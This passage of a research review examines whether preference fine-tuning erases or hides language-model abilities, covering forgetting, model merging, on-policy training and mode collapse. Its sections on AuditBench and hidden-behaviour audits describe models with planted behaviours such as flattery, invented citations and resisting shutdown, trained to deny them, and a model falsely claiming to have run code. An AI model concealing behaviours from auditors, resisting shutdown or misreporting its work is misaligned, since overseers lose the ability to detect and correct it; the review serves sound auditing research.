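Harmon and colleagues also tested whether model averaging could bring back what training had cost. For a pair of checkpoints with weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$, the merged model has weights

$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

They tried this and a related method that interpolates along a curve. Merging failed for two of the three models. When they merged the base version of Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5 Coder, even a small share of the other model's weights made the result worse. OpenThinker3 merged with its starting model often repeated words or numbers without reaching an answer. The first OpenThinker model improved slightly.

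The difference may be due to how far the weights had moved, since a path between two distant sets of weights can pass through settings at which the network does nothing useful. Harmon and colleagues measured this movement by dividing the length of the change in weights by the length of the original weights. The ratio was 87% for the Coder model, just above 20% for OpenThinker3, and 1.8% for OpenThinker.

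Yet how far a model moves is a poor guide to how much it forgets. OpenThinker barely moved and lost 12.6 points, while OpenThinker3 moved more than ten times as far and lost 8.4. None of these pairs compares a model before and after a preference step, so the failures of averaging don't contradict Lin and colleagues, who found it effective for models trained with RLHF.

### Instruction tuning and DPO on the same models

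In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) adapted seven released chat models to legal and medical work, using instruction tuning alone, DPO alone, or instruction tuning followed by DPO. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 4 to 80 billion parameters. For each field, the researchers assembled 60,000 example answers for instruction tuning, half of them specialised, and 126,000 preference pairs for DPO, 40% of them specialised. They trained the models for one pass through the data.

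CapTrack is a collection of 28 existing benchmarks, some of them adapted, that Thede and colleagues divide into three groups:

- CAN covers what a model can do when the prompt is ideal, such as recalling facts, reasoning, or working in other languages.
- WILL covers what it does by default, including when it refuses, how much it covers and how long its answers are.
- HOW covers whether it carries out instructions reliably, for example by keeping to a format, using tools or citing sources correctly.

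They report each change as a percentage of the starting model's score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as 10%. These figures cannot be compared with Harmon and colleagues' percentage points. Other language models judged 14 of the 52 measures, and replacing the judge changed the results by about one point on average.

Instruction tuning did by far the most damage. It had used different data from DPO, so Thede and colleagues repeated DPO under matched training conditions. Scores then fell by 2.7% on average under DPO, close to the original 2.4%, compared with 12.7% under instruction tuning. The choice of data evidently explained little of the gap.

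The averages combine very different changes. The table gives some of them for the legal data, averaged over the sizes within each family.

| Measure | DPO | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | Little change | Llama −4.3%, Gemma −11.3% |
| Reasoning | Llama −1.2% | Llama −8.2% |
| Work in other languages | About −9% in affected families | Llama −29.4% |
| Attempting requests with missing information | Not among the main losses | Llama −17.5%, Gemma −54.9% |
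| Length of answers | At most −6.7% | Qwen −3.4%, Llama −35.8%, Gemma −39.3% |

The largest loss within the CAN group was in the ability to use other languages, and it also occurred with DPO. This loss is easy to miss because other scores can rise at the same time. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a hard general-knowledge test and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests. The fall in French translation after InstructGPT's training was the same kind of loss.

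DPO also made models less likely to refuse unsafe requests, by 1.1% in Qwen and 7.1% in Llama. More strikingly, instruction tuning made Gemma and Llama increasingly refuse to attempt requests that were missing some necessary information.

Only some of this drift is a loss of ability. The Olmo 3 developers aimed for shorter answers, which lower the verbosity score. Llama and Gemma also used more than 40% less formatting, such as bullet points and tables, after instruction tuning. Averaging these changes with those in reasoning and translation exaggerates how much ability instruction tuning destroyed. The exaggeration doesn't reverse the ranking, though, because DPO also did less damage than instruction tuning to knowledge and reasoning.

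Some of the losses shrank when DPO followed instruction tuning. Llama's instruction-following score, which had dropped by 13.5%, recovered to within 1.7% of the original. The share of relevant points its answers covered went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it. Maths scores partly recovered, while code results were less consistent.

The reference model may partly explain the recovery. Thede and colleagues describe it as a frozen copy of the released model. If they also used that copy for the DPO runs that followed instruction tuning, DPO was pulling each model back towards a version from before the damage. In the usual sequence, the reference is the instruction-tuned model itself, which already has the damage, so DPO would not have this effect.

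The starting point also limits the result, because developers had already carefully tuned all seven models to follow instructions. Another round of imitation on 60,000 examples could easily undo some of that work. CapTrack therefore measures the effect of adapting a finished chat model rather than of turning a base model into one. There is less evidence on that original training sequence, although Olmo 3's recall scores and Laubrock's tests with AI-written text also showed no loss at the preference step.

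### Remedies tested with CapTrack

Thede and colleagues tested whether the drift arose because legal and medical data are too specialised. They replaced the legal data for their medium-sized models with equally large samples from Tulu 3, a general collection of instructions and preferences, and found no overall advantage. The general data made models slightly worse at maths and reasoning but better at handling rephrased questions, and it reduced refusals of unsafe requests further. Harmon and colleagues had found that variety helped, but they compared models that differed in many other ways, and the legal mixture already contained plenty of general data.

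Thede and colleagues then tried two ways of limiting how much instruction tuning could change a model. The first, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how much the model can change. Lower ranks preserved more of the old abilities, but the models learned less law. The second was to merge the tuned model with the original. Giving the tuned model more weight improved legal scores but increased forgetting. Both methods limit useful changes as well as harmful ones.

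### Training on a model's own answers

Instruction tuning may do more damage because supervised training usually uses text written by people or by another model, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. Researchers call the latter "on-policy" training, because "policy" is their term for the model that produces the answers.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on four small chat models. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The supervised training used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each relative to the others. A program checked every answer, so no human preferences were involved.

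The table shows points gained on the trained task, with the average loss on other tasks in brackets. A negative loss means the other tasks improved on average.

| Model and trained task | Supervised training | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 (27.8) | 18.4 (3.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 (38.5) | 14.6 (−0.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 (36.4) | 60.4 (−0.5) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 (5.6) | 17.0 (0.2) |
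| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 (14.6) | 8.4 (0.2) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 (29.2) | 29.2 (−0.3) |

Supervised training on Countdown also reduced Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval from 41.6% to zero, while GRPO left it at 42.0%. A model that loses every comparison has probably stopped writing chat answers at all, so the drop is weak evidence that Llama had lost the knowledge behind those answers.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out why it caused little forgetting. Models trained with GRPO still forgot little without the KL penalty, except when Llama was trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers as GRPO does, generally learned less but also forgot little. This left training on the model's own, current answers as the remaining explanation.

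These answers had to come from a fairly recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues sampled answers once from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them, a one-billion-parameter Llama gained on MMLU but lost 34.6 points elsewhere, more than the 28.9 points it lost when it imitated the larger model. Drawing new samples at the start of each pass through the data prevented most or all of the forgetting in the Qwen models they tested. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit without generating new answers at every step.

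### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation based on KL divergence. Most tasks have many good solutions, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the original model. For example, suppose that when asked for Australia's capital, the starting model answers "Canberra" 30% of the time, "It's Canberra" 9%, and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" 1%, and is wrong the other 60%.

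If training keeps the correct answers in their existing proportions, their probabilities become 75%, 22.5% and 2.5%, and the new model's divergence from the original is $\ln(1/0.4)$, or about 0.9. If a supervised dataset always uses the full sentence, the model must learn to give that sentence every time, and the divergence is $\ln(1/0.01)$, or about 4.6. Both models always answer correctly, but the second has moved about five times as far from the original by this measure.

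Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own samples in this way gives the distribution closest to the model's original one that contains only correct answers. For an idealised class of models, they also prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect solution nearest the original model.

In their main experiments, they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on maths, chemistry and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. As in Chen and colleagues' work, the rewards depended only on success or failure. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared supervised and reinforcement learning at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on older tests almost unchanged, whereas supervised training lowered them, most steeply when the new task was maths.

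They studied the cause in a much smaller network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd and also recognised clothing. They then trained it further on only the digits, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even number, so the task had many perfect solutions. The divergence from the original network, measured only on digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

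Because the digit task is simple, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which perfectly accurate labels lay closest to the original network's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On this evidence, any method that ends near the starting model would protect old knowledge as well as reinforcement learning does.

Chen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because they saw heavy forgetting after training on the starting model's own correct answers, as the theory recommends. But they had at most five samples per prompt, and imitating so few can pull a model well away from the distribution that produced them. This training left the small Llama with an estimated divergence of 39.3 on MMLU, compared with 4.1 after GRPO.

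Later tests have weakened the evidence linking divergence to forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their own runs, and when they compared the two supervised methods, larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with each correlation calculated from only six runs.

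*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to expect exceptions. Forgetting on an old task depends on how much the model's answers to that task's prompts change. Limiting change in its answers to the new prompts protects the old task only if the two kinds of prompt are sufficiently alike. The KL penalty in RLHF has the same weakness, because it limits change only on the new prompts.

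A further explanation comes from theory. Supervised training minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over answers from the training data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, which averages over the model's own answers. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model with one old and one new kind of behaviour. In this model, supervised training on new data alone drives the probability of the old behaviour to zero, while training with the reverse objective preserves that behaviour. Part of this result comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

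However, the reverse objective's target already includes the old behaviour, while the supervised data do not. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the result therefore depends on the targets as well as the objectives. If old examples make up a tenth of the supervised data, the best solution in the same analysis gives the old behaviour a tenth of the probability.

### From checkable answers to preferences

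These experiments explain less about preference fine-tuning than they seem to, because DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers, often from other models, and so isn't on-policy. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, using correct answers as the preferred ones and another model's mistakes as the rejected ones. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. The small losses under DPO in CapTrack must therefore have another cause. DPO's reference model may help limit them. It may also help that DPO's updates shrink once the model ranks a pair correctly, whereas supervised training keeps raising the probability of the given answer.

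Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between released reasoning models trained with supervision and those trained with reinforcement learning. The models also differed in data, size and starting point, which could hide a real effect of the training method. But if reinforcement learning were strongly protective in practice, we would expect to see some sign of it.

RLHF is on-policy, yet InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension and translation. One difference from training with a checker is the reward. A checker gives every correct answer the same score, so a model can stop changing once its answers are correct. A reward model scores some acceptable answers higher than others, so training keeps shifting probability towards the highest-scoring answers for as long as the KL penalty allows. The proof about reaching the nearest perfect solution doesn't cover this kind of reward.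 Chen and colleagues' simulations also suggest that a model trained on-policy begins to forget when the target is far from anything it already does.

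## The case that abilities and behaviours are hidden and not erased

If preference fine-tuning mostly hides abilities and behaviours, both should be easy to bring back, including the insults and bad advice that developers thought they had trained away.

Much of the evidence comes from supervised training, either of small models or on invented facts. Only the experiments on toxic language and planted behaviours use preference training.

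### Reviving skills after fine-tuning

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) suggested in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data. For example, a model trained on questions and answers may treat a list of solved examples as a question to answer instead of continuing the pattern. They tested this by making prompts look less like the fine-tuning data, for instance by translating them out of English. This restored some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had suppressed.

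In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for skills that survived fine-tuning in much smaller networks. They pretrained models to count particular letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b". In one version, the pretraining letter was almost always "a". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could answer correctly by counting "a" and adding one. Accuracy at counting "a" fell sharply after fine-tuning.

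Jain and colleagues suspected that the old skill was still there, underneath a small addition they call a "wrapper". When they removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the models could count "a" again and got worse at counting "b". Probes could still recover the number of "a"s from the network's internal activity, although less well when fine-tuning had used a higher learning rate. Retraining the models to count "a" took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had never learned to do it, which is a modest saving for a skill thought to be intact. But when the original training had included plenty of "b"s, the skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps.

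Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test on models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models in six ways to stop writing plot twists. Two of the six then wrote twists in 12% of stories, the same rate as a comparison model that had never seen twists in training. After 30 steps of retraining, those two wrote twists in 56% and 44% of stories, and the comparison model did so in 31%. By 3,000 steps all three were between 75% and 81%, so the advantage was visible only early on. Almost all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the researchers checked very few stories at each point.

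### DPO and toxic language

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, give the most direct evidence about preference fine-tuning. They ran DPO on GPT-2 medium, a small, old model, using pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was toxic text they produced by steering the same model. On 1,199 prompts known to draw out extremely toxic text, the model's average score on an automated toxicity detector fell from 0.453 before DPO to 0.208 after.

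To see how DPO had done this, they examined a part of each layer called the MLP block, which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the model's internal state $x$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is an activation function (not the logistic function in the DPO loss) whose output stays near zero unless its input is positive. Each "key" $k_i$ therefore controls how strongly the block adds the matching "value" $v_i$. Some values make swear words or insults more probable. Lee and colleagues found these by comparing all the values with a probe trained to recognise toxic comments.

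DPO left the toxic keys and values almost unchanged. Its tiny changes throughout the network together moved $x$ away from the toxic keys, so the block added less of the toxic values. Multiplying just seven of the toxic keys by ten raised the toxicity score to 0.458, about its level before DPO, without worsening the model's fit to ordinary text.

DPO left the toxic weights unchanged, which is stronger evidence that toxicity was hidden and not erased than the model's return to its original toxicity score. Multiplying toxic keys by ten would probably make any model more toxic. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's changes were small and spread out because preference training penalises departures from the reference model. If so, the penalty that preserves useful abilities also preserves the behaviours that developers are trying to remove.

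### Spurious forgetting

A model may retain a fact but no longer use it in the task it is given. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call the resulting drop in scores "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model from scratch on details about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original questions fell from almost 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

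To find out whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model could not relearn their birthdays from it. Even after all the training on new people, the model answered 96% of the test questions correctly, although its ordinary score had suggested a loss of 80% or more.

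Gradients for the old and new questions interfered strongly at the start of the new training, but this mostly hid the old facts rather than erasing them. We therefore can't determine from conflicting gradients alone whether the old ability is gone.

When Zheng and colleagues mixed in a fifth of the old data, accuracy on facts about the original people ended at 77%, compared with 11% without this replay. Since nearly all the facts survived without replay, it must mainly have kept them accessible.

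Zheng and colleagues also report a safety example that is less convincing. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to zero. Training on ten refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. But ten refusals could also teach a model to refuse everything, and that model would score perfectly on a test made up only of harmful requests.

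### Why forgotten facts can come back

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of what hides such facts. The researchers pretrained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group's facts came from separate lists, so no hometown, for example, appeared in both groups. They then trained the model only on new people whose facts came from B's lists. Recall of group A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the same new people continued, and then slowly declined. This training included nothing about group A, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse.

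The explanation starts from a simplified network, in which each fact $i$ has a key:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is common to all facts, much as questions about hometowns have similar wording. The vector $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. A layer with weights $W$ turns the key $k_i$ into a hidden state $h_i=Wk_i$, which the next layer uses to produce an answer.

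Suppose the network takes one training step of size $\eta$ on $n$ new facts, and let $\delta_b$ be the gradient of new fact $b$'s loss with respect to its hidden state. The step also changes the hidden state of an old fact $a$:

$$\Delta h_a=-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_b (k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b\approx-\eta\,\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

The specific parts of different keys are nearly at right angles, so every dot product is close to $\alpha$ and only the average gradient $\bar\delta$ remains. All the old hidden states therefore move in the same direction by about the same amount.

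If all the new answers are company names, the shift makes company names more probable after every prompt, including "The capital of Australia is". The model may then name a company, even though it still ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney". Palit and colleagues saw this pattern in the simplified network, where, at the worst point, most of group A's facts still had the correct answer ranked first among group A's answers.

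The network rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part of the state that identifies a particular fact. This does little harm while the new facts are still unlearned, but later it interferes with them too, so training reverses the shift and recall of the old facts recovers. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow decline at the end, which is lasting damage of the kind the overwriting view describes.

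Palit and colleagues tested the explanation on the language model OLMo 2 1B by training it on documents that stated new facts. When the facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before. When they were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of old facts never recovered, even after the model had learned every new fact. A product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the common shift still helped the model predict the new facts, and training did not reverse it.

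In both cases, removing the strongest single direction from each weight update brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts. Palit and colleagues used only one pretrained model, and they caution that the two kinds of facts differ in other ways.

None of this training used preferences. But preferred answers have a lot in common, such as a polite tone, so preference fine-tuning could plausibly produce a common shift too. The movement away from toxic keys in Lee and colleagues' experiment looks much like such a shift. If the shift keeps earning reward, more preference training will not bring the hidden abilities back.

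### Behaviours that outlast alignment training

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in language models so that researchers could practise finding them. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring one country. They also released smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. They planted the behaviours through supervised training on either example conversations or invented documents describing the model behaving this way.

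Many of these models readily admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method was KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. They marked admissions as bad and rewritten answers that did not reveal the behaviour as good. KTO reduced admissions more than supervised training on the rewritten answers did. Yet all 56 models still showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

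Preference training can therefore remove a model's admission of a behaviour and leave the behaviour in place. An auditor who relied on asking the model would miss it. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary preference fine-tuning, because Sheshadri and colleagues also marked examples of the planted behaviour as good. Their training encouraged the behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether it would have survived training against it.

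In May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported results closer to that question. It trained a model to act well in ethical dilemmas that resembled one of its tests for misbehaviour. The model then misbehaved less on that test, but no less on separate automated audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Training on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, did improve behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

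Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This evidence concerns alignment training in general, so it does not isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

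An auditor who does not know which context brings out a behaviour may never see it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose training the model to show the behaviour and seeing how easily it learns. If the behaviour is already there, a small change to the model should bring it out in ordinary contexts.

The auditor first collects a set $D$ of a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. The model then trains on them for $T$ steps, usually 100, but only a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of its trainable parameters can change. In most of the experiments these were the parameters of a LoRA adapter. A second language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. Because some behaviours are harder to learn than others, Kane and colleagues divide this score by the score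 after training with all the parameters:

$$R=\frac{e(M_{T,p},D)}{e(M_{T,1},D)}$$

Here $M_{T,p}$ is the model after limited training, $M_{T,1}$ is the model after full training, and $e$ is the score. If full training produces a score of 80 and training 5% of the parameters produces 60, the recovery ratio $R$ is 0.75. The ratio means little without a comparison, so the auditor repeats the procedure on a model believed to lack the behaviour, or on the same model with a different behaviour it is believed to lack.

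The choice of $p$ matters because no model learns anything with too few parameters, and every model learns the behaviour with too many. The table shows the values of $p$ at which Kane and colleagues found useful differences between models.

| Model | Hidden behaviour | Origin | Useful share of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five versions of Qwen3-8B | Agreeing with bad reasoning, omitting risks, resisting shutdown, giving impulsive advice, leaving tasks unfinished | Planted | 3–10% for most, 10–50% for unfinished tasks |
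| Seven AuditBench versions of Qwen3-14B | Various, including inventing citations and discouraging AI regulation | Planted | 10–20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Apparent distress after several turns of conversation | Arose naturally | 15–25% against other models, 5% against other behaviours |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claiming to have run code when it had not | Arose naturally | 5–10% |

Kane and colleagues trained the five Qwen3-8B versions to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Each had a control model trained with the same instructions but always to answer well. Limited further training distinguished the models from their controls where ordinary prompt-based tests had not, even though the training examples never mentioned the lack of review. The researchers then trained each of the five planted models on every behaviour, without the controls. In four of them,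 training 5% of the parameters brought out almost the full behaviour only when the behaviour being trained was the planted one. The method failed for the fifth behaviour, leaving tasks unfinished, which none of the models learned easily.

The AuditBench models provide a harder test because they had been trained with KTO not to admit their planted behaviours. Kane and colleagues kept the seven of the 13 models that showed those behaviours most clearly, and trained them on related ones. For instance, the model that invented citations was trained on examples that added a wrong author to a paper whose real author was in the prompt. All seven learned faster than ordinary Qwen3-14B.

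This tolerance for inexact examples may be useful to an auditor, but it makes fast learning harder to interpret. The model trained to withhold help that might harm animals also learned quickly to push vegan food on people who had asked for meat recipes. It had not been trained to do this and rarely did it beforehand, so its fast learning revealed a related tendency. The comparison model also received none of the AuditBench training, so other effects of that training could explain some of the difference in learning speed.

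The comparison models for Gemma were Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B, neither of which shows this kind of distress. Gemma reached nearly its full score with 15–25% of the adapter's parameters, while the other two did not. Gemma also needed fewer parameters to learn to express distress than to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence.

For Qwen3.6, the researchers relied on an earlier large search of prompts, which had found some that led the model to claim falsely that it had run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, the recovery ratio was 0.64 for false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours. But developers commonly train models against anger and drug advice, and that training may make those behaviours slow to learn even if traces of them remain in the network.

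The Gemma and Qwen3.6 results show that ordinary development can leave behaviours that are hard to find, but not that preference fine-tuning hid them. Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, so an auditor must already suspect it, and a positive result does not show the context in which the behaviour appears.

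### What the tests can get wrong

Researchers have used several kinds of test to distinguish a hidden ability or behaviour from an erased one. Each can mislead in both directions.

| Test | How it can wrongly suggest "hidden" | How it can wrongly suggest "erased" |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | The prompt gives away part of the answer | Nobody found the right prompt |
| Many samples | One answer is right by luck | The behaviour is too rare to turn up |
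| Probes | The probe reads information that the model itself cannot use | The network stores the information in a form that a simple probe misses |
| Editing the network | The edit creates the behaviour | The researchers edited the wrong part |
| Fast relearning | The model learns something new with the help of related skills | The training is too weak to bring anything back |

The most natural test is to try a better prompt, because this leaves the model itself unchanged. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues restored performance on old tasks by giving the model part of a correct line of reasoning, though the reasoning itself could have helped it solve the problem. Performance also recovered when they added meaningless text to the instructions. This is better evidence that the ability had survived, because the text contained no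 help with the task. An instruction-tuned model that can still write text like its pretraining data has also kept some of its earlier behaviour.

Sampling many answers suits open-ended problems better than multiple-choice ones. Pass@16, which researchers have measured on Olmo 3, counts a problem as solved if any of 16 answers is right, so random guessing would pass a four-option question 99% of the time. A test can also miss rare behaviours by sampling too few answers. If a model insults one user in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 answers will contain no insults.

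Probes show what information a network contains, but the model may never have been able to use it. Laubrock's probes could distinguish human-written from AI-written German text, but that does not mean the models could once make this distinction in their answers. Jain and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in their story experiment by also probing models that had never seen plot twists. Information that a probe finds equally well in those models cannot be a remnant of the lost skill.

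Editing a network can show what causes a behaviour, provided researchers compare the edits with similar ones elsewhere. Palit and colleagues made this comparison by removing random directions. Jain and colleagues chose which neurons to remove by measuring errors on the old task, so their search was a little like retraining. Still, removing a dozen neurons is unlikely to create a counting procedure that wasn't already there.

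Relearning is the clearest test of whether knowledge was hidden or erased when the lost facts are arbitrary. A model can't work out an invented person's birthday from related knowledge, so Zheng and colleagues' test on people left out of the retraining is persuasive evidence that the recovered facts had only been hidden. The 4% of facts that did not return may not all have been erased, since other training might have recovered some of them.

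This test is much harder to apply to a general skill, such as the French translation that InstructGPT partly lost. If the model improved after training on a few hundred French sentences, it might have regained the old skill, or it might have learned something new using the English and French it still had. Jain and colleagues could compare their models with one that had never learned the skill, but training a second GPT-3 without French would be extremely expensive. A cheaper check would be to train the original GPT-3 on the same sentences. If its translations improved just as much, InstructGPT's recovery would be poor evidence of a hidden skill. If they barely improved, GPT-3 could learn little from the sentences, and most of InstructGPT's recovery would have come from knowledge it already had.

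## The case that the preference objective itself narrows the answers

When a user asks for a random weekday, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time, according to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*. Its answers have narrowed, although it still knows the other six days. Researchers call severe narrowing mode collapse. This example can't show which stage of training is responsible, but we have a mathematical reason to suspect preference fine-tuning, because its objective is highest when a model gives nearly all its probability to whatever a modest majority prefers.

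### How a small majority takes nearly everything

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective introduced earlier depends on the answer probabilities $\pi(y)$:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, so both sums fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}=-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]+\beta\log Z$$

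Here $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$ is the solution DPO relies on. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, $J$ is highest when the KL divergence is zero, so $\pi=\pi^*$. RLHF and DPO therefore have the same ideal solution.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what this solution means when people disagree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share $p$ of people prefer answer A to answer B, the difference in reward is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The odds of A against B in the ideal solution are therefore

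$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives both the same probability. The table shows how often the ideal model gives answer A.

| $\beta$ | Odds of A against B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |
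| 0.01 | $4\times10^{17}$ | Almost 100% |

Developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues. At those values, the model almost never gives an answer that four people in ten prefer. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even perfect optimisation with unlimited computing power would not prevent this kind of collapse, because a collapsed model is often the correct solution to the objective.

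Real training usually stops short of the ideal solution, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. The change isn't always harmful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that much of this was probably random error. If A is right and 40% of raters simply made a mistake, it is useful for the model to follow the majority and give A 98% of the time. But if A and B are two equally good synonyms, or two views about how to reduce inequality, the same arithmetic removes variety that people might want to keep.

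### The penalty holds the narrowing back

Researchers disagree about the role of the KL penalty. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) and Rafailov and colleagues present it as a safeguard against collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to reward maximisation and describes the penalty as merely opposing it. But Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the penalty itself.

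The table supports the view that the penalty restrains narrowing, because A's share rises as $\beta$ falls. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a penalised model keeps some probability on every answer the reference model could give. That guarantee is weak in practice, because if 80% of people prefer A and $\beta$ is 0.1, B keeps a probability of about one in a million.

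The more useful part of Slocum and colleagues' argument is that $\beta$ controls two things at once. The penalty splits into two terms:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is large when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The other term is large when the model sticks to answers that were already probable. The proposed alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight $\alpha$. The ideal probability of an answer then becomes proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$, where $p$ is now the share of people who prefer that answer.

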